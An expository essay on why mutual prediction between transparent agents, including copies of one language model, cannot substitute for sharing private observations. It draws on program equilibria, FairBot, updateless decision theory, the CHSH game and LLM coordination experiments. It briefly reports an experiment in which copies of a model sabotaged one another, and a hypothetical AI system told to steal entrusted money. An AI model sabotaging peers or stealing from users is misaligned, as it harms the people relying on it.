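# Why mutual prediction of strategies cannot replace communicating private observations

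## Knowing how an agent reasons and knowing what it has seen

In mutual prediction, agents coordinate without messages by using knowledge of how their counterparts reason to work out what they will do. This is most plausible for agents that are unusually transparent to one another, such as programs that can read each other's source code or copies of a single AI model. The difficult cases involve private observations, which are things that one agent has seen and that its counterpart neither saw nor can work out from its own data. Two agents may understand each other's reasoning perfectly and still differ in what they have seen, which raises the question of whether that understanding can replace a message.

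In a simple example, agents A and B run identical code, and each controls one of a reservoir's two gates. A sensor at A's gate shows whether a surge of water is coming, which happens in one period out of ten. B's instruments read the same whether or not a surge is coming. In every period, the agents decide simultaneously whether to open their gates, so neither can see the other's choice first. They share a single payoff.

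| | Both gates open | Both gates shut | One open, one shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge (probability 0.1) | +10 | 0 | −20 |
| No surge (probability 0.9) | −20 | 0 | −20 |

The surge is the *trigger*, the event the agents want to act on together. If both could see it, they would open during every surge and stay shut otherwise, for an average of 0.1 × 10 = 1 per period. The only obstacle is that B lacks A's sensor. The agents' interests do not conflict, and there is no limit on how long or how well they can think.

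### The rule and its input

A *policy*, or strategy, is a rule that specifies what an agent does for each thing it might observe. If A observes x and follows policy f, and B observes y and follows policy g, their actions are f(x) and g(y). This definition is standard in the theory of teams whose members each see only part of their situation. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) defines a local policy as a mapping from an agent's own history of observations to its actions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for agents built on large language models, but it includes the agent's own past actions in the history and allows the policy to choose at random. Under either definition, what a teammate has seen can affect an agent's action only if it has affected that agent's own history.

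Suppose the shared code contains the most natural rule, which is to open if the input shows a surge and otherwise stay shut. Then f and g are the same function, both agents know it, and the rule would average 1 if both had a sensor. But only A has a sensor. In a surge, x shows the surge and A opens, while y shows nothing and B stays shut, so the team scores −20. Over many periods, the team averages 0.1 × (−20) = −2. Inspecting g would reveal no mistake, because the problem is B's input, y.

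*Mutual transparency* means that each agent knows the other's policy completely. A and B have it because each holds a copy of the other's code and can use it to simulate the other. B can run A's rule, f, on invented readings and learn that A opens when x indicates a surge and stays shut otherwise. B then knows f completely but still cannot tell which kind of period it is in. A knows B's rule, g, and knows that y never changes, so it can compute g(y) and predict that B will stay shut. A's best response is to stay shut as well, which avoids the loss of 20 but gives up the gain of 10, so the team misses every surge even though A predicts B without error.

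*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) notes that when an agent's policy involves no randomness, anyone who has the policy can infer the agent's actions from its history of observations alone. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires both its policy and its history, but transparency, as defined here, covers only the policy.

A's sensor reading is a *private observation*. If B's gate had a rain gauge that tended to rise before a surge, B could have at least partly inferred the surge. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives an exact test: a processor knows a fact at a given moment if the fact holds at every moment, in every possible run of the system, that looks the same to that processor. A surge period and a quiet period look the same to B, so B does not know that there is a surge. The test assumes that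 B makes every deduction its data permit, so B's ignorance is not due to slow or careless reasoning.

Both agents can also have private information at the same time. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of agents in the video game Minecraft, and defines information as private when the partner cannot observe it but needs its consequences to choose compatible work. In its example, one agent sees an order for a crafting table and the other sees which of the two must build it. The first agent should hand over either planks or a finished table, depending on that assignment. Because the definition refers to consequences, it also covers cases where the partner doesn't need the observation itself. An instruction to open, for example, would serve B just as well as the sensor reading.

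An instruction of that kind would need a *channel*, which is any process by which what one agent observes can change what the other observes. In symbols, a channel makes y depend on x. Hayler and colleagues use a game called Cat & Dog, in which Alice sees an animal and Bob has to guess which animal it is. Alice can switch a light bulb on or off at no cost, or she can pay to remove the wall that blocks Bob's view. Both are channels. Removing the wall lets Bob see the animal for himself, while the bulb helps him only if he knows which animal the light stands for.

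The last term is *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, explain how agents who share a model of the world can easily have common knowledge. If a statement is true in every state the world could be in, then everyone knows it in every state. "Everyone knows it" is then also true in every state, so everyone knows that too, and so on. The code at the two gates is common knowledge in this way, because A and B run it in every period. The surge is not, because it occurs in only a tenth of periods, and when it does, someone on the team knows about it but not everyone does.

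Halpern and Moses draw the same distinction by where knowledge comes from. They borrow from the psycholinguists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall the idea that a group can acquire common knowledge in two basic ways. One is membership of a community, as when licensed drivers all know what a red traffic light means. The other is being present together when something happens. For computers, membership corresponds to information that designers put into the processors before they join the system, such as shared code. Presence is much harder to reproduce, and Halpern and Moses warn that imitating it by passing messages runs into serious problems. They also point out that if the processors share one memory and draw all their knowledge from it, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge. This does not apply to A and B, which share a program but keep separate memories.

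### Copies of one language model

Two running copies of a language model are in much the same position as A and B. They have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any given text. Each copy also has its own context, which is the text it has received so far, including instructions, messages, files and the results of its own actions. The weights correspond to the function, and the context corresponds to its input. The analogy is imperfect because models usually pick their words with some randomness, so even copies with identical contexts can respond differently.

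Copies of the same model do behave alike when their contexts are alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists only context, software scaffolding and the underlying model as things that distinguish one agent from another. In one of the company's experiments, 30 agents built on the same model came online together to write a game, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". An agent could have done well at guessing another's branch name by considering what it would choose itself.

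In another experiment from the same series, Anthropic set three instances of one model to work on a shared program and told each to convert it into a different programming language, without telling any of them that the others existed. The agents quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. An agent could not have learned by introspection which language its neighbour had been assigned, because the assignment was in the neighbour's context and not in the model's weights. The experiment does not show how much of the damage came from ignorance, because the instructions were also incompatible. Still, in many of the runs that ended well, the agents left notes in files or in the log of code changes, and came to see the others as colleagues with conflicting orders.

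People who build teams of identical agents routinely give them ways to communicate. Anthropic's manual *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a feature of the company's coding tool in which a lead agent launches teammates that run on the lead's model by default. The teammates load the same project files as an ordinary session but do not receive the lead's conversation history, so each agent has a mailbox file through which the others can send it messages. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running one model wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in its own isolated virtual machine, so the developers added a shared database that the agents used to claim tasks, exchange notes and record what they had finished.

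*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much such sharing helps. It compared copies of a model that worked alone with copies that could write to a shared directory, using ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. A communicating team solved as many tasks as a group of independent agents four times its size. The independent agents had the same weights and the same puzzles, but none could use what another discovered partway through. The figure does not isolate the value of a single private fact, since a team with a shared directory can also divide up the work. Park and colleagues add that even copies may do better working independently when computing power is short or when there is no clear measure of progress.

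### The coordinated attack and its two versions

Halpern and Moses take the best-known story about coordinating over an unreliable channel from the computer scientist Jim Gray, who told it in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops on either side of a valley, with the enemy below. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and a messenger may get lost in the dark or be captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will attack with him. Halpern and Moses explain that the generals can never arrange an attack, even if every messenger happens to get through. The theorem holds because a messenger could have been lost, whether or not one was.

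That theorem concerns how good the channel has to be. The two standard versions of the story give different reasons why the generals need a channel in the first place.

In Halpern and Moses's version, the divisions start the night with no agreed plan of attack. The first general wants both divisions to attack simultaneously at some time the next day, but the second general knows neither this nor the hour. Both generals can see into the same valley, and the story gives neither any special information about the enemy.

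In Morris and Shin's slightly different version of the story, the attack, if it happens, will be at dawn. The first general has received a highly accurate intelligence report on whether the enemy is prepared, and the second general has not. A joint attack succeeds only against an unprepared enemy. The second general may therefore know the whole plan, "attack at dawn if the enemy is unprepared", and still be unable to carry it out, because he cannot tell whether the enemy is prepared. Morris and Shin remark that the difference between the versions is unimportant for the impossibility result, and they are right about that, because the proof requires only that at least one message must arrive, whatever the reason.

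The two-gate example belongs with the second version. The surge corresponds to the unprepared enemy, A to the general with the intelligence report, and opening a gate to attacking. In Morris and Shin's version, a successful attack is worth 1, staying put is worth 0, and any failed attack is worth −M, where M is large. Dividing the reservoir payoffs by ten gives 1, 0 and −2, which is the same pattern with a milder penalty. Their enemy is prepared with probability δ, and δ is 0.9 in the reservoir example.

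The difference between the versions matters a great deal for mutual prediction. If two generals have no agreed hour but know they had the same training, each might choose dawn because he expects the other to, and neither would need to send a messenger. The agents that converged on "mvp-game-loop" did something similar without trying to match. However, 12 of the 30 chose another name, and generals who insist on certainty could not march on those odds. Whether better reasoners could close that gap is an open question, but it is clear that they would be trying to predict each other's choice.

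If the generals in Morris and Shin's version had the same insight into each other, the second general could predict that the first will attack if he learns that the enemy is unprepared and hold back if he learns that it is prepared. The second general already knew this, because it was the plan. Shared reasoning might supply a plan if the generals lacked one, but it doesn't tell the second general which report the first received.

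## The case for prediction: what agents can coordinate without a message

Two generals who have never agreed on an hour could still both attack at dawn, if dawn stands out from the other hours and each expects the other to notice. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often coordinate this way, by settling on a *focal point*, an option that attracts attention for reasons that may have nothing to do with its merits. In *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games*, Hawke counts focus among the psychological devices real agents use to overcome coordination problems.

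Eighteen of Anthropic's 30 game-writing agents used the name "mvp-game-loop" without trying to match, so the chance that two chosen at random both used it is about 35% (18/30 × 17/29). Copies of one model could do much better if they tried to match. If each worked out which name the model chooses most often and used that name every time, they would always agree.

A focal point depends on accidents of labelling and habit. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a method that relies on reasoning alone, which he called *superrationality*. He applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a version in which the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other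 player gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. The standard analysis therefore predicts that both will defect, although both would prefer the outcome in which both cooperate.

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) quotes Hofstadter's reply that if reason dictates an answer, every ideal reasoner in the same situation will reach it. Two such players will either both cooperate or both defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so they should cooperate. By the same reasoning, players in any symmetric game should ignore the outcomes in which they choose differently and pick the best of the rest. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reproduces a similar argument by J. V. Howard, who compares the players to two good students doing the same sum.

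Superrationality is controversial as a defence of cooperation. One player's choice does not cause the other's, and the game theorist Ken Binmore objected that a rational player must also be ready for opponents who reason differently. The controversy matters less for agents like A and B, who share a single payoff and so have no temptation to defect. They only need superrationality to pick out one joint outcome, which it can do whenever one matching choice is better than all the others. It does not settle the choice when there is a tie, so generals who would win equally well at dawn or at noon still need a focal point.

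### Programs that read each other's code

Superrational players have to trust that they reason alike, but programs can check whether they do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and then chooses its player's move. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

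The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Howard and the economist R. Preston McAfee had already found it in the 1980s. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Cooperation therefore no longer depends on a disputed argument about what similar reasoners will do.

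The method also works in games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate Tennenholtz's general theorem. Programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, provided that each player gets at least what he could secure if the others tried to minimize his payoff.

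The copy-only program is fragile because it compares text. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that an extra space in one program would break the agreement. So would rewriting its rule as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", which means the same thing. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

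Their alternative, *FairBot*, cooperates if it finds a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The outcome is much less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each will cooperate only if it finds a proof that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

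A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 settles the matter. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. The argument that Barasz and colleagues give, which builds on an unpublished proof by Vladimir Slepnev, runs as follows:

1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Suppose that P is provable. Then there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates and a proof that the second does.
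3. Each FairBot's code tells it to cooperate if there is a proof that the other cooperates. Both therefore cooperate, and P is true.
4. The axioms of arithmetic are strong enough to carry out this reasoning, so they prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, they prove P. Each FairBot's search succeeds, and both cooperate.

No computer can search through infinitely many proofs, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that FairBots that check only proofs up to a fixed length still cooperate with each other if the limit is large enough. If the limit is too small, they find no proof and defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) verifies the cooperation of length-limited FairBots in the proof-checking language Lean. The two programs need not be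 copies, and Barasz and colleagues show that they can use different programming languages and axioms.

Löb's theorem can lead programs to the worse outcome as well as the better one. Oesterheld told Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the proof. By the same argument, two programs that each look for a proof that the other will defect, and defect if they find one, will defect against each other. The FairBots cooperate because their programmers made them look for a proof of cooperation, so the programmers had already settled part of the plan.

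Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find, as Cooper and colleagues note, but it is usually possible to run the network and see what it does. However, if two programs each try to run their opponent and copy its action, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this with the *ε-grounded FairBot*, which cooperates immediately with some small probability and otherwise runs its opponent and copies what it does.

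Suppose that probability is one in ten. The first program makes a random draw, and one time in ten it cooperates at once. Otherwise it runs the second program, which makes its own draw and may run the first again. The chance that the chain is still going after n draws is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 1% after 44 draws and approaches zero as n grows. The chain therefore ends with probability one, after ten draws on average. The last program to run cooperates without looking at its opponent. Each earlier program copies the move of the program it ran, so the first program also cooperates, however long the chain is.

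Cooperating with this program is still better than defecting, despite its random element. A player who always defects gets 4 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.3, while cooperating gets 3. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that the equilibrium holds as long as the probability of immediate cooperation is at most two thirds, the point at which the defector's average reaches 3. The note also proves that a proof-based FairBot and a simulation-based one will cooperate with each other. Programmers who have never spoken and who use different methods can therefore write programs that cooperate, though the copy-only program still defects against both FairBots.

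Simulation becomes harder with more than two players. If each program simulates two others nine times out of ten, every run starts 1.8 more on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which lets them coordinate how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Every program needs access to the shared sequence, although it contains no information about what the other programs have observed.

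Prediction can be valuable even when only one side can predict the other. In an example from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), Alice considers entrusting $100,000 to an AI system whose maker may have instructed it to steal the money. If she has no way to check, she walks away. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the system, there is an equilibrium in which she does so five times out of six and the maker cheats only 7% of the time. Compared with walking away, Alice gains $16,250 on average and the maker gains $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both sides better off in a broad class of games in which distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle. In some other games it leaves both worse off, for example when cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

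A partial view of the other program may be enough, as long as it reveals something about how the program behaves. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if players can always substitute a program that looks the same to their opponent but acts differently, equilibria without randomisation have exactly the same outcomes with transparency as in the ordinary game.

### Copies that receive different inputs

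In the games so far, the programs work from the same payoff table. Agents that observe different things can sometimes coordinate without messages too. Wei Dai, who developed *updateless decision theory*, described an example in 2010.

An agent learns that someone has just copied it and given one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees its own number and must go left or right. They cannot talk. If they go different ways, each gets $10. If they go the same way, they get nothing. Superrationality in its simple form doesn't help, because it has both copies make the same choice. If each tossed a coin, they would go different ways half the time and earn an average of $5 each.

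The original version of Dai's theory also fails. Under this theory, each copy looks at its number and picks the choice with the best consequences, taking into account what that choice implies about the other copy. Suppose that if copy 1 goes left, copy 2 does too. By symmetry, if copy 1 goes right, so does copy 2, and either choice earns nothing. Suppose instead that copy 2 always does the opposite. Then either choice earns $10, so copy 1 might as well go left. But copy 2 can reason the same way and also go left.

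Dai's solution was to choose a whole policy before looking at the number. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the procedure formally. The agent considers every possible policy f and calculates its expected utility:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over all the ways E that events might unfold. U(E) is how good each would be, and M(f, E) is the probability that it would happen if the agent followed f. This calculation uses no input at all. Only after finding the best policy, f\*, does the agent look at its input x and perform the action f\*(x). With two inputs and two actions, there are four policies to compare:

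| If the number is 1 | If the number is 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | $0 |
| Right | Right | $0 |
| Left | Right | $10 |
| Right | Left | $10 |

The last two policies tie for best. Because the copies run the same code, they break the tie the same way, perhaps by taking whichever comes first in the list. Each copy then looks at its number. Copy 1 goes left, copy 2 goes right, and both collect $10.

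The copies see different things, take different actions and never fail, which makes this the hardest case for the view that different observations always require a message. Dai's method also avoids the awkward question of what one copy's choice implies about the other's, because both copies are choosing the same policy.

However, the copies can coordinate largely because handing out the numbers 1 and 2 in effect assigned them different roles. Copy 1 knows that the other copy must have the number 2, so neither number is a private observation in the strict sense. Suppose instead that each copy receives a different number from 1 to 100. Under the best shared policy, a copy goes left if it has one of 50 chosen numbers and right otherwise. Whatever number one copy has, 50 of the 99 numbers the other could have would send it the opposite way, so the two earn an average of about $5.05, hardly more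 than they would by tossing coins.

Policy selection can also work with observations that really are private, if each agent's best action depends only on what it has seen itself. If A and B controlled gates on two separate rivers, each with its own sensor and flood risk, the best policy for both would be "Open your gate when your own sensor shows a surge." Neither would gain by learning the other's reading.

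Dai considered the solution straightforward only for agents with the same code and preferences. Agents from different developers might list the policies in different orders and so break the tie differently. Even identical copies need the same description of the problem before they set their inputs aside, or they will choose from different lists.

### Language models without a channel

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 53,000 one-shot games that tested how well 13 language models coordinate. Two were commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the other 11 were open-weight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. In the two-player games, separate instances of a model saw the payoff table and knew only that their counterpart was the same model. They could not communicate, and each gave a probability for every available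 action. The researchers rotated the action labels to control for any tendency to favour the first option.

The score compares the pair's combined payoff with that of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. The baseline, N, is the lowest combined payoff of any symmetric equilibrium. O is the best possible combined payoff, W is the worst, and a is what the pair achieved. If a is at least N, the score is (a − N)/(O − N). Otherwise it is (a − N)/(N − W). A score of 0 matches the baseline, 1 is the best possible result and −1 is the worst.

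In a two-player game, suppose one player gets 3 and the other gets 2 if they choose the same action, and both get nothing if they choose different actions. Players who randomise according to the equilibrium average 1.2 each, or 2.4 together. A pair that always matched would get 5 together, and a pair that matched three times out of four would average 3.75. On a scale where the equilibrium total is 0 and perfect matching is 1, the second pair would score about 0.52.

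Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. The other models varied more:

| Type of game | What makes it difficult | GPT-5.6 Luna | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | The players must choose the same action | 0.86 to 1.00 | Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B came close to the commercial models |
| Stag hunt | Cooperation pays most but is risky | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.7 to 0.9 for Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B |
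| Public goods | Each player bears the cost of contributing | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.7 to 0.9 for Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each player does better by defecting | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.65 |
| Battle of the sexes | The players want to match but prefer different outcomes | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mixed, with −0.88 for Gemma 4 e4B |
| Chicken | Both want to hold firm, which is disastrous if both do | 0.86 to 1.00 | −0.21 to 0.76, mostly near 0 |
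| Anti-coordination | The players must choose different actions | 0.86 to 1.00 | Several below −0.5 |

Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that thinking alike helps when players need to match and hurts when they need to differ. The open-weight models fit this pattern well. In anti-coordination games, several kept making the same choice as their counterpart and did much worse than they would have by choosing at random.

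The commercial models' success in anti-coordination needs a different explanation. In a game with two actions, identical agents that receive identical inputs and randomise independently will choose differently at most half the time, so they cannot get close to a score of 1. Some difference in what the two instances saw must have helped them. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the players had no index to break the tie, but they also say the instances played as Player 1 and Player 2. If the instances could tell which player they were, they may have used their roles the way Dai's copies use their numbers.

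It is also unclear how much the models gained from knowing they faced a copy. The experiment had no condition in which they believed they were playing a stranger. In games with both a good and a bad equilibrium, the baseline is low enough that a model that just aimed for the largest number in the table would sometimes beat it.

The results were much worse in teams. Sinishaw and colleagues ran games between two teams of two or three agents, using only the open-weight models because of the cost. With two actions, eight of the 11 models scored below the baseline in three of the six types of game. All of them beat it in threshold games, where a team needs a target number of its agents to choose an action. With three actions, nearly all the scores fell below zero, and even the two strongest models had clearly positive scores only in threshold games. One possible reason is that three teammates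 can split between two actions in only four ways, but among three actions in ten ways. The largest model in these games had 14 billion parameters, so we can infer little from these results about what stronger models could do.

### What the agents already share

In each of these successes, unlike in the two-gate example, either all the agents have the information that determines the best joint action, or no agent's best action depends on what the others have seen.

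In these examples, no agent needs information that only another agent has. Schelling's generals both know which hours are available. Hofstadter's players have the same payoff table, and Fourny stresses that their coordination requires no telepathy, only the same logic and assumptions. Howard's students get the same answer because they have the same sum. Tennenholtz's programs and the FairBots need only read each other's code to work out what the other will do. The ε-grounded FairBot makes random draws that its opponent cannot see, but when two of them meet, they cooperate whatever the draws. Dai's copies have different numbers, but each needs only its own. Sinishaw and colleagues showed every model the full payoff table, so no model had anything to report, unlike Alice in the Cat & Dog game, who alone sees the animal. Game theorists have extended program equilibrium to players with private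 information, but that raises the further question of whether a player's report can be believed.

Hawke uses two stories about generals to distinguish lacking an agreed plan from lacking a fact needed to make one work. In the first, the armies share a goal and understand their situation, but they have not agreed on a time to attack and cannot communicate. Hawke concludes that they might win by luck but cannot guarantee it. In the second, the generals can communicate perfectly and agree on any plan, but they can be sure of winning only if they attack during the changing of the guard, and neither knows when that is.

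In the first story, mutual prediction could let the generals coordinate without a message. If they were copies that followed the same rule, such as "attack at the earliest hour that would bring victory", and worked from the same facts, they would choose the same hour every time. In the second story, they could predict each other perfectly and still not know when the guard changes.

Halpern and Moses's generals could also use prediction to form the plan they lack, provided that the first general's wish to attack follows from what both can see in the valley.

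## The case for communication: why a known strategy does not reveal its input

Suppose B knows A's code completely, has unlimited computing power and never makes a mistake. In each period of the two-gate example, B still has to decide from its own input, y, which is the same whether or not a surge is coming. B therefore opens with the same probability, q, in both cases, whether or not its rule involves chance. B can use what it knows about A to pick a better rule, which may have a different q, but no rule can make q higher in a surge than in a quiet period.

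This caps the team's score. In a quiet period, the team loses 20 whenever B opens, whatever A does. In a surge, A can do no better than to open exactly when B does, which earns 10 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The team's average per period is therefore at most

0.1 × 10q + 0.9 × (−20q) = −17q

Because q cannot be negative, the average cannot exceed 0, and the team reaches 0 only if B never opens. If B always opens, q is 1 and the best possible average is −17. The full list of plans without randomness is short, since A has four possible rules and B has two:

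| A's rule | B always shut | B always open |
|---|---|---|
| Always shut | 0 | −20 |
| Open only in a surge | −2 | −17 |
| Open only in a quiet period | −18 | −20 |
| Always open | −20 | −17 |

Randomness doesn't help. If B opens its gate 40% of the time by tossing a coin that only B can see, A cannot match B's choices, and the team averages −8. If both agents see the coin, A can match B during surges, which raises the average to −6.8, still worse than leaving both gates shut. Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010) explain in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* that the average score of any strategy that uses chance is a weighted average of the scores of strategies that don't, so it cannot exceed the best of those scores.

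A message works because it changes B's input. If A can tell B about the surge without error before they act, B can open in every surge and stay shut otherwise, and the team averages +1.

The value of the message depends on how uncertain B is. If surges came in a fraction p of periods, the team would earn 10p on average with a perfect message and 30p − 20 by always keeping both gates open. When p is 0.9, the team gets 9 with a message and 7 without one, so agents who know only that the trigger is very likely can do nearly as well as agents who communicate. The gap is widest when p is two thirds, where the team gets about 6.7 with a message and nothing without one.

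A simpler bound applies whatever the payoffs are. Suppose two equally likely situations look alike to B but require different actions. If B does the right thing in one with probability q, it does the right thing in the other with probability at most 1 − q. Its success rate is therefore at most ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½. Zhu and colleagues state the same limit in their Minecraft study. With n such situations, each requiring a different action, the limit is 1/n.

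When a team cannot accept any errors, a principle called Knowledge of Preconditions applies. Moses (2016) proves it in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*. If a fact must be true whenever an agent takes some action, the agent must know that fact whenever it takes the action. In one of the paper's examples, a cash machine may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. When the machine loses its connection to the bank, it has to refuse Alice, even though she has plenty of money.

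To prove this, suppose an agent acts without knowing the required fact. By the definition of knowledge, there is another possible moment that looks the same to the agent but where the fact is false. If the agent's information determines what it does, it also acts at that moment and breaks the rule. The possible moments are those that can arise when every agent follows its program, so the proof already assumes that each agent fully knows everyone's code. If the designers of the two gates forbade B to open in a quiet period, B could never open.

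### What B learns by running A

B needs to be told what A saw, even though it has A's code. It could run A and copy its action, roughly as the ε-grounded FairBots do, but it can run A only on invented readings, whereas A can run B on B's real input. By trying every possible reading, B can build a complete table of what A would do. It still can't tell which row applies, because all it knows about A's actual reading is the 10% chance of a surge that it started with.

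B cannot learn A's reading by adding more layers of simulation. B could run a copy of A that runs a copy of B, and so on to any depth, but every copy of A would need a reading as input, and B would have to make each one up. Connecting the simulation to A's real sensor would supply the actual reading, but that connection would be a communication channel.

The FairBots do not have this problem, since each program's input is the other program's source code. When one FairBot runs the other, it must supply its own code as the input, and it already has that code.

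*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between two ways to simulate a player who chooses randomly. In *pure-strategy simulation*, the simulator learns which action the other player's program will take. In *mixed-strategy simulation*, it learns only the probability of each action, because it cannot predict the program's random draws. The paper's example is a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A player with pure-strategy simulation beats this robot every time. A player with mixed-strategy simulation learns only that each move has a probability of one third, which is no help. B's knowledge is of this second kind. From its table and the known frequency of surges, B can infer that A would like to open 10% of the time.

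Whether simulation reveals an action or only its probabilities can determine whether it is worth paying for. In the earlier example of Alice and her $100,000, paying for a simulation could benefit both sides because it revealed what the AI system was about to do. Kovařík and colleagues show that this benefit disappears if she can learn only the probabilities. In their version, Bob's robot either makes a $40,000 profit and splits it with her or steals the money. If Alice simulates, Bob does best with a robot that cooperates five times out of six. Trusting this robot earns her nothing on average, since five gains of $20,000 balance one loss of $100,000. She could not recover the simulation fee, so she doesn't simulate, and in the only equilibrium she walks away. Learning only the probabilities, called mixed-strategy simulation, does help in some other games, for example when Alice can also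 lend on safer but less profitable terms.

Bob exploits Alice's ignorance, whereas A and B share a goal and do worse only because B is uninformed. Random draws also differ from sensor readings. If A's draws came from an ordinary random-number generator, B could reproduce them all by copying the generator's starting value along with A's code. A copy of A made before a surge would not contain the surge, because it comes from outside the program.

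### When both agents have something to report

In the gates example, only A has private information, whereas the CHSH game gives private inputs to both players. A referee sends one random bit, s, to Alice and another, t, to Bob, with all four combinations equally likely. Each player then answers 0 or 1 without communicating. They win by giving different answers if both inputs are 1, and by giving the same answer otherwise. They know the rules and can agree on any plan beforehand, so each can know the other's policy completely.

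A plan without randomness consists of four answers: Alice's answers to 0 and 1, written a₀ and a₁, and Bob's, written b₀ and b₁. To win every time, the plan would have to meet four conditions:

| Alice's input | Bob's input | Condition for winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a₀ = b₀ |
| 0 | 1 | a₀ = b₁ |
| 1 | 0 | a₁ = b₀ |
| 1 | 1 | a₁ ≠ b₁ |

The first three conditions make all four answers equal, which contradicts the fourth, so no plan can win on more than three of the four input pairs. Always answering 0 wins on three, so the best success rate is 75%. Of the 16 possible plans, eight win on three pairs and eight win on one. Choosing among the plans at random cannot raise this limit, because the resulting success rate is an average of theirs.

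The difficulty is that both players have private information. If Alice knew that Bob's input was 1, she could make up for his not knowing her input by changing her answer when her input changed, while he kept his fixed. If she knew that his input was 0, she could keep her answer fixed. But she cannot learn his input from his code, so she has to choose one policy for both cases.

Alice and Bob win on all four input pairs if Alice sends Bob one bit, her input. Alice always answers 0, and Bob answers 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

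The players can do better than with a shared coin if they share two entangled particles. Particles are *entangled* if their joint state links them in a way that goes beyond ordinary uncertainty about each one. Measurements on them can then agree and disagree in patterns that no shared plan could produce. Cleve and colleagues describe how to use such a pair in the CHSH game. Alice measures her particle at an angle of 0° if her input is 0 and at 45° if it is 1. Bob uses 22.5° for 0 and −22.5° for 1. Each player answers with their measurement result, and the results match with a probability equal to the squared cosine of the difference between the two angles. For the three input pairs that call for the same answer, the difference is 22.5°, so the results match about 85% of the time. For the fourth, which calls for different answers, the difference is 67.5°, so the results differ about 85% of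 the time. The players therefore win about 85% of the time whatever their inputs are, and no other use of entanglement does better.

The gap grows when the players must win many rounds at once. *Consequences and Limits* considers single games, but *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game* (2026) proves that players without entanglement can win all of n simultaneous rounds with probability at most about 0.809ⁿ, or 12% for ten rounds. Entangled players can win all ten with probability about 21%, and players who send one bit per round always win all ten.

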